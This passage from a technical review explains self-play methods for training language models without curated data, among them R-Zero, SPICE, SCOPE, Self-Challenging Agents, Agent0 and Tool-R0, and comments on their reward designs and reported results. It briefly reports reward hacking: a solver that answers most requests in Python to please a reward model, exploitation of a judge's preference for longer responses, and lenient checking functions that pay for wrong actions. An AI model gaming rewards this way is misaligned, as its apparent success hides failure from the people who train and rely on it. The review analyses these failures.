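The paper does report the widely cited fall from 79% to 63%, but that is the milder of two estimates. Both estimates rely on a model's answers, which may also be wrong on hard questions. Both show accuracy falling at every step. Most of the improvement came in the first iteration, when the gold answers were best.

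This was partly because the questions became harder. As judged by GPT-4o, the solver from the first iteration answered 59% of that iteration's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third's. Voting still helped, since 63% of the answers chosen by vote for the third set were correct, while no version of the solver scored above 50.5% on that set.

An invented example shows how a wrong answer gets into training. The challenger asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5, but not by both. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, and ten numbers are in both groups. Removing those ten from each group leaves 40 + 10 = 50. A solver that subtracts them only once gets 50 + 20 − 10 = 60, which is the answer to the more familiar question without "but not by both".

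Suppose six of the ten answers are 60, three are 50 and one is 70:

1. Agreement is 0.6, so the challenger earns 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 for the question, before any repetition penalty.
2. Six is between three and seven, so the question enters training with 60 as its gold answer.
3. The solver makes five new attempts, of which three give 60 and two give 50. The mean reward is 0.6. In the simplest version of GRPO, each wrong attempt has an advantage of +0.4 and each correct one −0.6.
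4. The update makes the mistake more likely and the correct reasoning less likely.
5. In the next iteration, this solver votes on the gold answers to new questions. If it now makes the same mistake seven times in ten, the wrong answer wins more easily.
6. Once the mistake appears eight times in ten, the filter removes such questions as too easy. The mistake remains, and training has no more questions of this kind that might correct it.

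If the six answers had been 50 instead, R-Zero would have given the same rewards, because it measures only agreement. Voting works well when wrong answers differ from one another, since a correct answer can then win with four votes out of ten, but it fails when many attempts make the same mistake. R-Zero also rewards the challenger most for questions on which the solver is evenly split, where a few votes can decide whether the gold answer is right.

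A model can very often repeat the same mistake across several attempts at a question. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a system for questions about videos, computes the true answers by running programs, so they can be compared with the most common of a model's eight answers. That answer was wrong, or tied with another, for 56.8% of questions with a 4-billion-parameter model and 48.2% with an 8-billion-parameter one. With the smaller model, all eight attempts agreed on the same wrong answer for 21.3% of questions, and a filter that keeps only questions with high agreement would keep all of these.

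*JURY-RL* (2026) takes a model's most common answer to a problem, tries to confirm it with a formal proof, and compares ways to reward the model when the proof fails. Giving no reward in those cases led to scores 4.8 points higher on average than rewarding the most common answer anyway. Rewarding a randomly chosen answer also did slightly better than rewarding the most common one.

Incorrect gold answers don't fully explain why R-Zero eventually declined. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first iteration, when about 71% of its gold answers were correct, measured against Gemini. A model with 4 billion parameters was still improving when only 48.8% of its gold answers were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on its own output also makes a model lose variety or amplifies its biases.

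R-Zero performed worse when one model played both roles. Its gold answers were less accurate from the start (63.4%, against 71.0% with separate models), and its score peaked after one iteration. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but overconfidence can't corrupt its gold answers because the interpreter computes them.

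### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" means that nobody supplies tasks or answers while the model trains on tasks it invents, but the model still depends on a great deal from outside. R-Zero's lead author therefore overstated the method's independence when telling the technology news site VentureBeat that AI trained this way is "no longer limited by the scope of human knowledge or data".

Most of the outside data comes in through pretraining, when the model learns from human mathematics and code. This probably explains why the same procedure helps some models much more than others. Absolute Zero added 10.2 points to the 7B Qwen coding model and 3.2 to Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and colleagues suspected that pretraining for the Qwen2.5 models included question-and-answer text, which would have given some of them a head start.

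People also write the prompts. R-Zero's prompt describes the challenger as an expert in setting competition mathematics problems and specifies questions that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The model can follow this prompt only because it has already learned what such competitions are like. But the restriction to mathematics mattered little. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the 8B model's mathematics average rose by about half a point and the 4B model's fell by about a third of a point.

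Absolute Zero depends on the interpreter for every correct answer, and on three puzzle types and rules for valid programs that Zhao and colleagues set. Their definition of the method explicitly includes an environment that checks the answers. The interpreter is much more reliable than a vote, but it limits the method to questions whose answers a program can check.

Finally, somebody has to decide when to stop training. The 4B model performed best after three iterations of R-Zero and worse after four, and smaller models peaked earlier. Huang and colleagues could see the decline because they had benchmarks with known answers, whereas the solver's agreement with itself would not have revealed it.

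### Language Self-Play and the systems of 2026

Many requests to a language model have no single correct answer, so neither an interpreter nor a vote can judge the response. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead used a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. One Llama model with 3 billion parameters acted as both the challenger, which wrote instructions, and the solver, which responded to them. The solver's reward was the score, and the challenger's reward was the negative of the average score, so the challenger did best when it wrote instructions that the solver handled badly.

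That reward does not exclude impossible instructions. After 1,000 iterations, one of the challenger's examples was a request for a working submarine that runs on a scuba tank. In some experiments the game degenerated into nonsense, and with one reward model the solver learned to hack the reward by answering most requests in Python, whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues countered this by having the original model score the quality of each instruction and response, and adding that score to both players' rewards.

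With this addition, the trained model won 40.6% of comparisons against the original on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, with GPT-4o as judge. The original would win about a third of comparisons against itself, with the rest split between ties and losses. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions reached 40.9%. Self-written instructions therefore worked almost as well as existing ones, but the reward model and the Llama model's earlier instruction training still came from outside.

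Work in 2026 has tried to improve or replace the majority vote. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) extends R-Zero by giving each task to several versions of the solver and rewarding the challenger when they disagree. This can expose a mistake that one version makes consistently, but not one that they all share, and it still treats the majority answer as correct. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a judge. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) drops voting and uses a verifier to decide what counts as success, while training the challenger to set tasks at the edge of the solver's ability.

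Other systems extend the idea to images and long texts. In *MM-Zero* (2026), one role invents a picture and a question about it, another writes code that draws the picture, and a third answers the question. Training therefore needs no outside images, and the trained models improved on a range of visual reasoning tests. *LongZero* (2026) trains models to reason over long texts, also without outside data.

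*Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that use a search tool, and reports that they match or exceed strong agents trained on curated questions and answers. The "zero" refers only to the absence of such curated data, because the search tool constantly brings in outside information. SPICE, whose developers compared it with Absolute Zero and R-Zero, also uses outside text, but to write the questions and supply the gold answers.

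## How does a model make training questions out of documents?

In *SPICE* (Bo Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a document and writes a question about it, together with the answer. The same model then tries to answer the question without the document. Four models were trained this way, and each reached a higher average score than it did with R-Zero or Absolute Zero. Two other groups have since rerun the method and found that it beat R-Zero, but by smaller margins.

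### Why the solver doesn't see the document

In R-Zero, the challenger and the solver have access to the same information. When a question is too hard for the solver, the challenger usually can't answer it either, so R-Zero has to rely on a vote. SPICE gives the challenger a text that the solver doesn't see. The challenger can take the gold answer from that text, even when the model would get the question wrong from memory.

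Taking answers from documents limits invented facts. A model that writes both question and answer from memory may make up a fact, store it as the correct answer and later earn a reward for repeating it. Documents also cover subjects that the model might never have written questions about on its own.

SPICE uses a document to write each question but has the solver answer without it, because otherwise many questions would only test whether the solver could find the right line. This is the reverse of retrieval-augmented generation, a common technique in which a program looks up documents to help a model answer.

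### One round of training

1. The training program picks a passage of up to about 6,000 tokens at random.
2. The challenger decides whether the passage suits a multiple-choice question with four options or a free-form question. The answer to a free-form question has to be a whole number, a mathematical expression or a short phrase.
3. The challenger makes eight attempts at a question with a gold answer. Its prompt tells it to combine several pieces of information, include all the context the solver will need and solve the question itself as a check.
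4. The solver answers each valid question eight times without the passage. A program compares every answer with the gold answer to set the solver's reward.
5. The challenger's reward for each question depends on how many of the eight answers were correct. An invalid question earns −0.1.
6. Both roles share one set of weights, and training updates them with Dr. GRPO. It subtracts the mean reward separately for each role, so the solver's rewards don't affect the challenger's advantages.

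Every answer in SPICE is a letter, a number, an expression or a short phrase, so a simple program can check it whatever the subject. Unlike Absolute Zero, SPICE therefore isn't limited to code.

### The challenger's reward

The challenger earns most when the solver gets half of its answers right. If p is the pass rate, the variance of the solver's results (a measure of how mixed they are) is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. The reward for a valid question is

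exp(−(Var − 0.25)² / 0.02)

If six of eight answers are correct, p is 0.75 and the variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. That is 0.0625 below the maximum. Squaring it gives 0.0039, dividing by 0.02 gives 0.195, and exp(−0.195) is about 0.82. The last column applies R-Zero's formula to the same pass rates:

| Correct answers out of eight | Variance | SPICE's reward | R-Zero's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
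| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.234 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.1875 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.109 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The variance reward in *SPICE* depends only on the pass rate, p, because the program marks each answer as simply right or wrong. *SPICE* nevertheless describes the reward as capturing the full spread of the solver's answers. Since 0.25 − p(1 − p) equals (p − ½)², the formula simplifies to exp(−(p − ½)⁴ / 0.02). This is a flatter version of R-Zero's reward that treats three, four and five correct answers almost alike. More importantly, SPICE counts agreement with the document's answer, while R-Zero counts agreement with the majority answer.

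An invalid question is only slightly worse for the challenger than a valid one that the solver always gets right. Suppose that four of the challenger's eight attempts are invalid and earn −0.1 each, while the other four earn 1.00, 0.82, 0.37 and 0.04. The mean is 0.23, and each question's advantage is its reward minus that mean. The best question has an advantage of +0.77, the one that earned 0.04 because the solver always gets it right has −0.19, and each invalid one has −0.33.

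This reward can favor flawed multiple-choice questions. If a question leaves out something essential and the solver picks one of the four options at random, it will match the gold answer in two of eight attempts on average, and the challenger's expected reward will be about 0.68. That is more than the challenger earns for a sound question that the solver answers correctly seven times out of eight. Free-form questions are safer because a solver that has to guess will almost never match the gold answer.

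### The eclipse example

*SPICE* shows questions the challenger wrote from the same passage at two points in training. The passage, about the scale of the solar system, gives the diameters of the Sun (1,391,000 km) and the Moon (3,475 km) and the distance from the Earth to the Sun (149,600,000 km). It also explains that the Sun and the Moon look the same size in a solar eclipse.

After 50 training steps, the challenger generated a question about the Moon's width, which the passage states directly. After 480 steps, it generated one about an alien civilization whose moon is also 3,475 km wide, orbits at 374,000 km and perfectly eclipses a star as wide as the Sun. The solver had to calculate how far the civilization's planet is from the star.

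If the moon and the star look the same size, their distances are in the same ratio as their widths. The star is 1,391,000 / 3,475 ≈ 400.3 times as wide as the moon, so it is 400.3 times as far away, at about 149.7 million km. The nearest option is 149.6 million km. Early in training, the solver guessed that stars are about a thousand times farther away than moons and chose 374 million km. Later, it set up the ratio, calculated the distance and checked that the two apparent sizes matched.

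This example also shows a limit of grounding. The gold answer, the distance to the Sun, comes from the passage. But the moon's distance of 374,000 km does not appear in the passage as the paper prints it, so the challenger probably calculated it to fit that answer. If it had miscalculated, the gold answer would have been wrong for the question, even though it was the correct distance to the Sun.

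### What SPICE achieved

The team used 20,000 documents, half from a collection of mathematical web pages and half from a more general one. Training ran for 640 iterations on four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over eleven benchmarks, seven in mathematics and four in general reasoning. The "fixed stronger challenger" was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters that wrote questions from the same documents but did not learn from the results.

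| Base model | Before training | Fixed stronger challenger | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 43.0 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 45.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

These results seem to depend on an adaptive challenger as well as on the documents. On three of the four models, the fixed challenger did worse than Absolute Zero, even though it had the documents and was much larger than the models it was teaching.

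The large gains on OctoThinker are partly misleading. OctoThinker-3B rose from 3.5% to 26.8% on GPQA-Diamond, one of the general benchmarks, but its graduate-level science questions have four options each, so random guessing would score about 25%. Presumably the base model was failing to give its answers in the expected format, and most of its gain on this test came from learning to do so.

Some of SPICE's lead may come from differences other than the source of its questions. SPICE trained its solver on eight answers per question, R-Zero on five and Absolute Zero on one, and each method used a different training algorithm.

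Some of the detailed results also look odd. The main table gives SPICE 44 separate scores, one for each model on each benchmark, and 19 of them match the best other score for that model and benchmark to the decimal place. On OctoThinker-8B, this happens on seven of the eleven benchmarks, and the matching score may come from R-Zero, Absolute Zero or the fixed challenger. A few ties are unsurprising on a small test such as AMC, a mathematics competition on which most scores are multiples of 2.5. They are much less likely on MMLU-Pro, which has thousands of questions, yet SPICE and R-Zero both score 37.4 there. The first author's web article about SPICE, updated in June 2026, repeats the same averages. I would give the exact margins little weight until another group reproduces them.

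### Which parts of the method matter?

The team tested variations of SPICE on Qwen3-4B. The paper reports an overall average for each and also lists the eleven scores behind it. For three of the variations, the two don't agree:

| Variation | Reported average | Average of the listed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPICE | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| General documents only | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Mathematical documents only | 43.2 | 45.0 |
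| Multiple-choice questions only | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Free-form questions only | 43.7 | 45.1 |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| Reward of 1 unless all or no answers are correct | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| R-Zero's reward | 43.6 | 43.6 |

On the listed scores, mixing both kinds of document and both kinds of question works no better overall than using only mathematical documents or only free-form questions, although the team concluded that the mixture works best. With the mixture, the model averaged lower in mathematics than with mathematical documents alone (50.6 against 53.4) but higher in general reasoning (35.0 against 29.8). Mathematics counts for more in the overall average because seven of the eleven benchmarks are mathematical.

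In the comparison of rewards, the row for Absolute Zero's reward should show SPICE with its documents and only the reward formula changed. However, its eleven scores are identical to those in the main table for the complete Absolute Zero method, which uses no documents. The 4.2-point gap between that row and full SPICE is therefore weak evidence about the reward. The comparison with R-Zero's reward is more useful, and that reward came within 1.3 points of SPICE's own.

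Removing the documents altogether lowered the score from 43.9 to 40.7. Elsewhere, the paper reports 44.9 for the full system. According to the first author's article, the 43.9 came from a controlled run, and the full system also has mixed question types and the variance reward. This explanation fits the other results only loosely, because just switching to R-Zero's reward lowered the score to 43.6. Either way, the documents seem to add about three points on this model.

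A version with an untrained challenger also improved less than full SPICE. To see how each role changed, the team froze one of them at step 200 and paired it with later versions of the other, using 128 documents:

- When later challengers wrote questions for the step-200 solver, its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%.
- When later solvers answered questions from the step-200 challenger, the pass rate rose from 55% to 85%.

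The second result shows that the solver improved at this kind of question. It also shows why the challenger has to keep changing, since a question with a pass rate of 85% gives the challenger a reward of only about 0.47. The first result is harder to interpret. Later questions may require more reasoning, as the eclipse example suggests, but the pass rate would also fall if more gold answers were wrong or more questions were unclear.

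### What other groups found

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WIST*, reran SPICE and R-Zero on the same four base models. SPICE again improved all of them, by 3.9 to 12.0 points, and again beat R-Zero every time. But its lead was much smaller:

| Base model | SPICE's lead over R-Zero in the original paper | Lead in the *WIST* rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.4 | 0.5 |
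| OctoThinker-3B | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The rerun used only mathematical documents, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because the original paper's scores show no loss from that restriction. The *WIST* team was promoting a rival method, so it had less reason to tune SPICE carefully, but the same was true of R-Zero. A lead of half a point is too small to mean much by itself, though the order was the same on all four models, which is somewhat reassuring.

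*CasePlay* (2026) tested SPICE in medicine, using 4,281 published case reports. It first trained each model on a small set of worked examples. After this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 63.1 on seven benchmarks. SPICE raised that average only to 63.7, and R-Zero lowered it to 62.4. Smaller models gained more from SPICE. Qwen3-4B rose from 54.4 to 57.2 and OctoThinker-3B from 39.4 to 41.1.

*CasePlay* examines why the gains were small. A case report contains many clues about symptoms, treatment and outcome, but SPICE's challenger kept using the most obvious ones. Its questions soon covered about a third of the source text, and later questions added little new coverage. The paper also scores questions with a pass rate of exactly 50%, which receive the highest reward, on whether they combine several clues, require real reasoning and offer plausible wrong options. Of these questions, 31.3% scored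 0.6 or less out of 1.

These weaker questions were less useful for training. Starting from 63.1, the model reached 63.5 after training on a random selection of the questions and 64.3 after training only on those that scored above 0.6. A balanced pass rate is a poor guide to whether a question is useful for training, because the solver may get half its answers right either because it is learning to reason about the case or because two options look equally plausible.

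*CasePlay* addresses both problems. Its program lists up to four important points in each report and prompts the challenger with each in turn, and the challenger's reward includes a score for quality. The solver model gives this score, and its scores correlated fairly well (0.705) with those of DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model. With these changes, Qwen3-8B reached an average of 66.2. With an untrained challenger writing the questions, it averaged only 63.2, almost the same as at the start. In Absolute Zero and in one of R-Zero's two tests, by contrast, most of the improvement remained without challenger training.

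### What the documents supply

In SPICE, the model writes the questions, but much of what makes them useful comes from people. Human writers supplied the facts, the explanations and often the numbers that become gold answers, and other people selected the document collections. SPICE's first author acknowledges that the method's deeper limitation is that its tasks still come from human experience. He also suggests that the supply of documents limits improvement, rather than the training loop, because he saw no saturation with 20,000 documents. This evidence is thin, since the run lasted only 640 iterations.

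The general documents helped most with general reasoning and the mathematical ones with mathematics, so whoever selects the documents influences what the model learns. Good collections don't exist for every subject. *WIST* found plenty of curated medical text but no comparable collection for physics, so its physics test of SPICE had to use mathematical documents.

*WIST* collects documents from the web as it trains. The model starts with only the name of a subject and divides it into narrower topics, and a program searches for pages on each. The system then returns more often to topics that produced questions with a pass rate near 50%. *WIST* beat SPICE on three of the four base models. On the smallest, SPICE scored 25.2 and *WIST* 24.5, and the team suspects that small models cope badly with the noise in ordinary web pages.

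Documents make it easier to get a gold answer right, but don't guarantee it. The text may be wrong, or the challenger may confuse two figures, miss a condition or make an arithmetic mistake while writing a harder question. The solver then loses reward for answering correctly, as it does in R-Zero when the majority is wrong. SPICE prompts the challenger to quote the relevant passages and solve its own question, but the same model is still checking its own reading.

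The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) groups Search Self-play with SPICE, but Search Self-play has a stronger safeguard. Its challenger writes questions for agents that use a search engine. Before a question is used for training, the system gives a model all the pages the challenger found and tests whether it can reach the stored answer. This is meant to reject questions whose answers the pages don't support, although similar models can make the same mistake when reading them.

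### SCOPE: tasks without a single correct answer

SPICE is limited to questions with short answers that a program can check. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to open-ended tasks such as writing a plan, a summary or a long explanation. They trained a challenger and a solver from the same model and kept a third, unchanged copy as a judge.

The challenger starts from a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes a task. The judge reads the source material and writes a rubric, a list of specific things that a good response should contain. The solver sees only the task, but it can search for documents before it responds. The judge then checks the response against each item in the rubric, and the score is the share of items satisfied.

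Suppose a rubric has five items, and four attempts at the task satisfy three, two, four and three of them. The scores are 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, and their mean is 0.6. The part of the challenger's reward that depends on difficulty is 1 when the mean is 0.5 and falls linearly to zero at means of 0 and 1, so here it is 0.8. The solver trains only on tasks with a mean score between 0.2 and 0.8.

The information is unequal here too, since the challenger and the judge work from documents that the solver has to find for itself. Kwan and colleagues express this with two conditions. The task has to depend on the document, and the rubric has to contain something from the document that the task doesn't reveal. If G is the rubric, d the document and q the task, the second condition is

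I(G; d | q) = H(G | q) − H(G | q, d) > 0

H measures uncertainty, so the formula requires that someone who already knows the task could predict the rubric better after reading the document. If the task alone were enough to predict the rubric, the solver could satisfy the rubric without finding anything out. The rubric doesn't have to be correct to meet this condition, so a judge that misreads the document can still meet it.

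Kwan and colleagues trained three models that could already follow instructions, for three iterations each. They compared them with the same models trained on about 9,000 existing prompts, many with rubrics from more powerful models. The scores are averages over eight open-ended benchmarks, which a newer OpenAI model graded:

| Model | Before training | SCOPE, iteration 1 | SCOPE, iteration 3 | Existing prompts |
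|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

Training with SCOPE worked about as well as training on the existing prompts. In creative writing, SCOPE did better on all three models, while training on the existing prompts made two of them worse. The models trained with SCOPE also improved by 7.8 to 13.8 points on short-answer questions, a type not used in their SCOPE training.

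Part of the improvement came from learning to use the search tool. The models learned the format for repeated searches in iteration 1, which produced most of the total gain for Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. Qwen3-8B then got better at both searching and writing answers between iterations 1 and 3. Kwan and colleagues found this by pairing the searches of one version of the model with the answer-writing of another. Better searching helped more with questions that needed several linked facts, and better answer-writing helped more with simple ones.

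The challenger had to keep learning here too. When the team froze it after iteration 1, the solver's average score on its tasks rose to 0.71 by iteration 3, so the tasks had become too easy. Qwen3-8B then reached only 40.5 on the benchmarks, compared with 43.1 when both roles kept training.

Unlike the judge in Self-Rewarding Language Models, SCOPE's judge does not change during training. Training therefore cannot lower its standards, but the solver can still learn to exploit its weaknesses. The judge tends to prefer longer responses, so SCOPE reduces the reward for responses above a certain length. Without that penalty, Qwen3-8B cut its reasoning short to make room for longer answers, and its benchmark average fell to 32.8, well below where it had started. Removing the gates that reject vague or irrelevant tasks also left the model slightly below its starting score.

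Writing the rubric was harder for the judge than grading responses. Kwan and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter judge with smaller and larger models in one of these jobs at a time. When the grader ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the benchmark average varied by only 0.7 points. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics, the average fell by 2.8 points, while a 32-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.5. The smallest model often left out the dates, amounts and names in the source, so almost any response on the right topic could satisfy its rubric.

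## How does an agent with tools write tasks and check them?

SPICE and SCOPE both judge text. An agent, a language model that acts through tools, often has to change something instead. When a customer asks an online shop's agent to return a skateboard, the agent succeeds if the shop's database lists the skateboard as returned. A program can check this, but every new task needs a new check. In Self-Challenging Agents, the model writes both the check and the code that tests the check.

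In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, on tasks it had written itself. This raised its average success rate in four test environments from 12.0% to 23.5%. Only about one in twenty of the tasks it drafted for the shop environment passed every test and could be used for training.

### The four parts of a task

The challenger explores the environment before it writes a task. In Retail, which simulates the shop, it receives a customer's ID and uses the tools to look up the customer's account, orders and products. It can then write a task about an order that exists in the database. Each task consists of an instruction, a checking function, an example solution and three failure cases, near misses that should not count as success. Zhou and colleagues call this format Code-as-Task because everything except the instruction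 is Python code.

In one of their examples, a customer called Olivia Nguyen wants to return a skateboard:

| Part | In this task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Olivia's name and email address, and a request to return the skateboard from order W112 with a refund to PayPal | Tells a simulated customer what to ask for |
| Checking function | Looks up order W112 and returns "true" if the returned item is the skateboard and the refund goes to the right PayPal account | Sets the agent's reward |
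| Example solution | The tool call that makes this return | Shows that the task is possible |
| Failure cases | Calls that are slightly wrong, for example with another item or payment method | Show that the checking function rejects mistakes |

A program resets the database and runs the code. It accepts the task only if the checking function returns "true" for the example solution and "false" for every failure case. Otherwise it sends the error back to the challenger, which can revise the task.

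If order W112 did not exist, the example solution would fail and the program would reject the task. If the checking function only checked whether the order's status had changed, the example solution would pass, but so would a return of the wrong item, which the failure cases would expose. If the instruction left out Olivia's name and email address, the task would still pass every check, because the example solution already contains the order and item numbers and runs without the instruction. But the agent knows only what the customer tells it and what it can look up, so it could not find her account.

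The skateboard task also has a small gap, since three near misses can't cover every possible mistake. Its checking function checks only the first item on the list of returns, so an agent that also returned other items could still earn the reward.

### What the tests reject

Zhou and colleagues measured how many of Llama's draft Retail tasks passed as they added requirements. For each set of requirements, they collected 50 rollouts on the tasks that passed, and one of them read every rollout to check whether its reward was right. They also included an earlier method, PAE (Proposer-Agent-Evaluator). In PAE, the model writes only an instruction, based on the tools' documentation, and later judges whether the agent succeeded.

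| What a task needs | Drafts that pass | Main fault in the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction (PAE) | – | Vague or impossible requests |
| A checking function that runs | 47.7% | Impossible requests, such as returning an order that doesn't exist |
| An example solution that passes it | 9.5% | Checking functions that accept wrong actions |
| Failure cases that all fail it | 5.2% | Instructions that leave out necessary information |

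Requiring an example solution removed many impossible tasks but raised the share of tasks with lenient checking functions. Some of these functions returned "true" even if the agent did nothing. Any example solution passes such a function, whereas many tasks with good functions are removed because their example solution is faulty. For example, if 50 of 1,000 drafts have a function that accepts anything, and the example solution is right for a tenth of the other 950, then 95 sound tasks and all 50 lenient ones pass. The share of lenient tasks rises from 5% to 34%.

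The failure cases seemed to stop the agent from earning rewards without doing what the instruction asked. The labeller found no instance of this among 50 rollouts on tasks that had passed every test, though with so small a sample the true rate could still be several percent. Many rollouts still failed through no fault of the agent, mostly because the instruction was incomplete, such as a request to return "one of my latest orders" without saying which. Zhou and colleagues had deleted order numbers from finished Retail instructions so that the agent would have to identify the customer first, which may have made some instructions vague.

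The failure cases probably removed the more harmful kind of error, since rewarding a wrong action teaches the model a mistake. Failing an impossible task mostly wastes computing time, because the basic version of Self-Challenging Agents trains only on successful rollouts. Vague tasks are somewhat worse than impossible ones because the agent may guess correctly and learn to guess.

Established benchmarks can have a similar weakness. In the Airline environment, an agent that took no action would pass 40% of the existing test tasks, so Zhou and colleagues excluded those tasks.

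Strict tests take a lot of compute. At a pass rate of 5.2%, getting 800 tasks takes about 15,000 drafts. Writing the Retail tasks took 32 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, compared with 24 hours for the agent's attempts at them. The tests also made Llama-3.1-8B's tasks more alike in difficulty, as measured by the length of the example solution. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama as challenger, the range of difficulty hardly changed, so a stronger challenger may lose less variety.

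### What training on the tasks achieved

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 tasks the model had written itself, using 12,000 rollouts, and tested it on tasks from existing benchmarks. Besides Retail and Airline, these covered Calculation, where the agent uses tools to plan trips or decode messages, and Web Browsing, where it looks for facts on a set of artificial web pages. In a separate experiment, the small model wrote the tasks, the 70-billion-parameter Llama attempted them, and the small model learned to imitate the larger one.

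| Environment | Before training | PAE | Self-Challenging Agents | Taught by the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% | 43.2% |
| Web Browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| Retail | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% | 28.9% |
| Airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% | 32.2% |

The average success rate nearly doubled, but more than 60% of the gain came from Web Browsing. The improvement in Airline is too small to mean much. Its percentages are consistent with a test of 30 tasks with four attempts at each, which would mean the model went from three successes to five out of 120 attempts.

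PAE barely helped when the small model judged its own attempts. When the larger model made the attempts, PAE's tasks were nearly as useful as those of Self-Challenging Agents, with an average of 30.1% against 32.2%. In that setup, the small model imitated every attempt, successful or not, so the accuracy of the rewards didn't matter. This suggests that Code-as-Task helps mainly by making rewards accurate, although a stronger model may also cope better with PAE's vague instructions.

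These results come from offline training, in which the model makes all its attempts before its weights change. In Calculation, the team also tried online training, in which the model keeps making new attempts as it improves. This raised the success rate from 31.8% to 43.2%, the same score the model reached by imitating the larger one. But online training was less stable, and in one GRPO run that the team had not tuned carefully, the success rate suddenly dropped to zero at the end.

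Better tasks would have helped further. Zhou and colleagues wrote five example tasks for each area of Calculation, had Llama write similar ones from detailed documentation, and inspected the results by hand. Online training on 800 of these tasks worked better than training on 800 tasks from Self-Challenging Agents. But the handwritten examples resembled the test tasks, so task quality may not explain the whole difference.

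### Why 800 tasks worked and 200 did not

More training data can mean more tasks or more attempts at the same tasks. In Calculation, more attempts always raised the success rate on the training tasks. On the test tasks, more attempts slightly lowered the success rate with 200 training tasks and helped only a little with 400. Test results improved steadily with more attempts only when there were 800 training tasks.

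Calculation covers four areas with about six tools each, so 200 tasks average only 50 per area. A model can learn to solve those 50 without learning how each tool behaves with other inputs or in other combinations, and more attempts then mainly reinforce solutions to tasks it has already seen. With 800 tasks, the same tools appear in more situations, and the model does better by learning how they work.

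Even then, the model mostly learned things specific to one environment, such as that the hotel-booking tool in Calculation requires named arguments, or that a shop agent should ask for the customer's email address and postcode before looking up an account. A single model trained on the tasks from all four environments averaged 23.0%, slightly below the 23.5% average of four separately trained models.

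The challenger's weights also stayed fixed, unlike SPICE's, so it didn't learn to write harder tasks as the solver improved. The models were small and are now old. Even GPT-4o averaged only 40.0% in these environments. A current model might gain more or less from the same method.

### Agent0: a tool for solving, not for checking

*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains the challenger as well. It builds on R-Zero and lets the solver run Python code while it works on mathematics questions. As in R-Zero, the challenger's reward is highest when the solver's answers are evenly split. The challenger also gets a bonus each time the solver uses Python, up to four times per question.

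Even though the solver can run Python, Agent0 still uses the most common of its ten answers as the gold answer. Running code prevents arithmetic slips, but it can't show whether the code answers the question. Xia and colleagues reduce the effect of wrong gold answers by making smaller updates when the solver's answers disagree. This helps when the majority is narrow, but not when most attempts share a mistake.

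Giving the untrained Qwen3-8B access to Python raised its average mathematics score from 49.2 to 53.2. Training it with Agent0 raised the score to 58.2, so training accounted for 5.0 of the 9.0 points gained. With the 4-billion-parameter model, Python alone added 1.6 points and training another 8.3.

With an untrained challenger, the 8-billion-parameter model finished at 46.8, below its score before any training. Without the bonus for using Python, it finished at 48.7. Over three iterations, the solver's average number of Python uses per question rose from 1.65 to 2.60, but the bonus rewards such use, so the increase doesn't show that the questions needed more code. The questions do seem to have become harder, since the first-iteration solver's pass rate fell from 64% to 51%, though wrong majority answers could also have contributed.

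### Tool-R0: inventing the tools as well

*Self-Challenging Agents* needs working tools and a database, which people have to build. In *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the challenger makes up the tools too. It writes a user's request, a list of tools with their parameters, and the correct tool call as the gold answer. The solver writes a call, and a program checks it without running the tools, by comparing its tool name, parameters and values with those in the gold answer.

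The challenger earns part of its reward for consistency. The tool in the gold answer has to be on the menu, the call has to include all the required parameters, and the call's values have to appear in the request. This last requirement lowers the reward for a request that leaves out the order number, a fault that Code-as-Task couldn't detect. But it also discourages tasks in which the agent has to look something up. Olivia's task would lose this part of the reward because the skateboard's item number is in the shop's database, not in her request.

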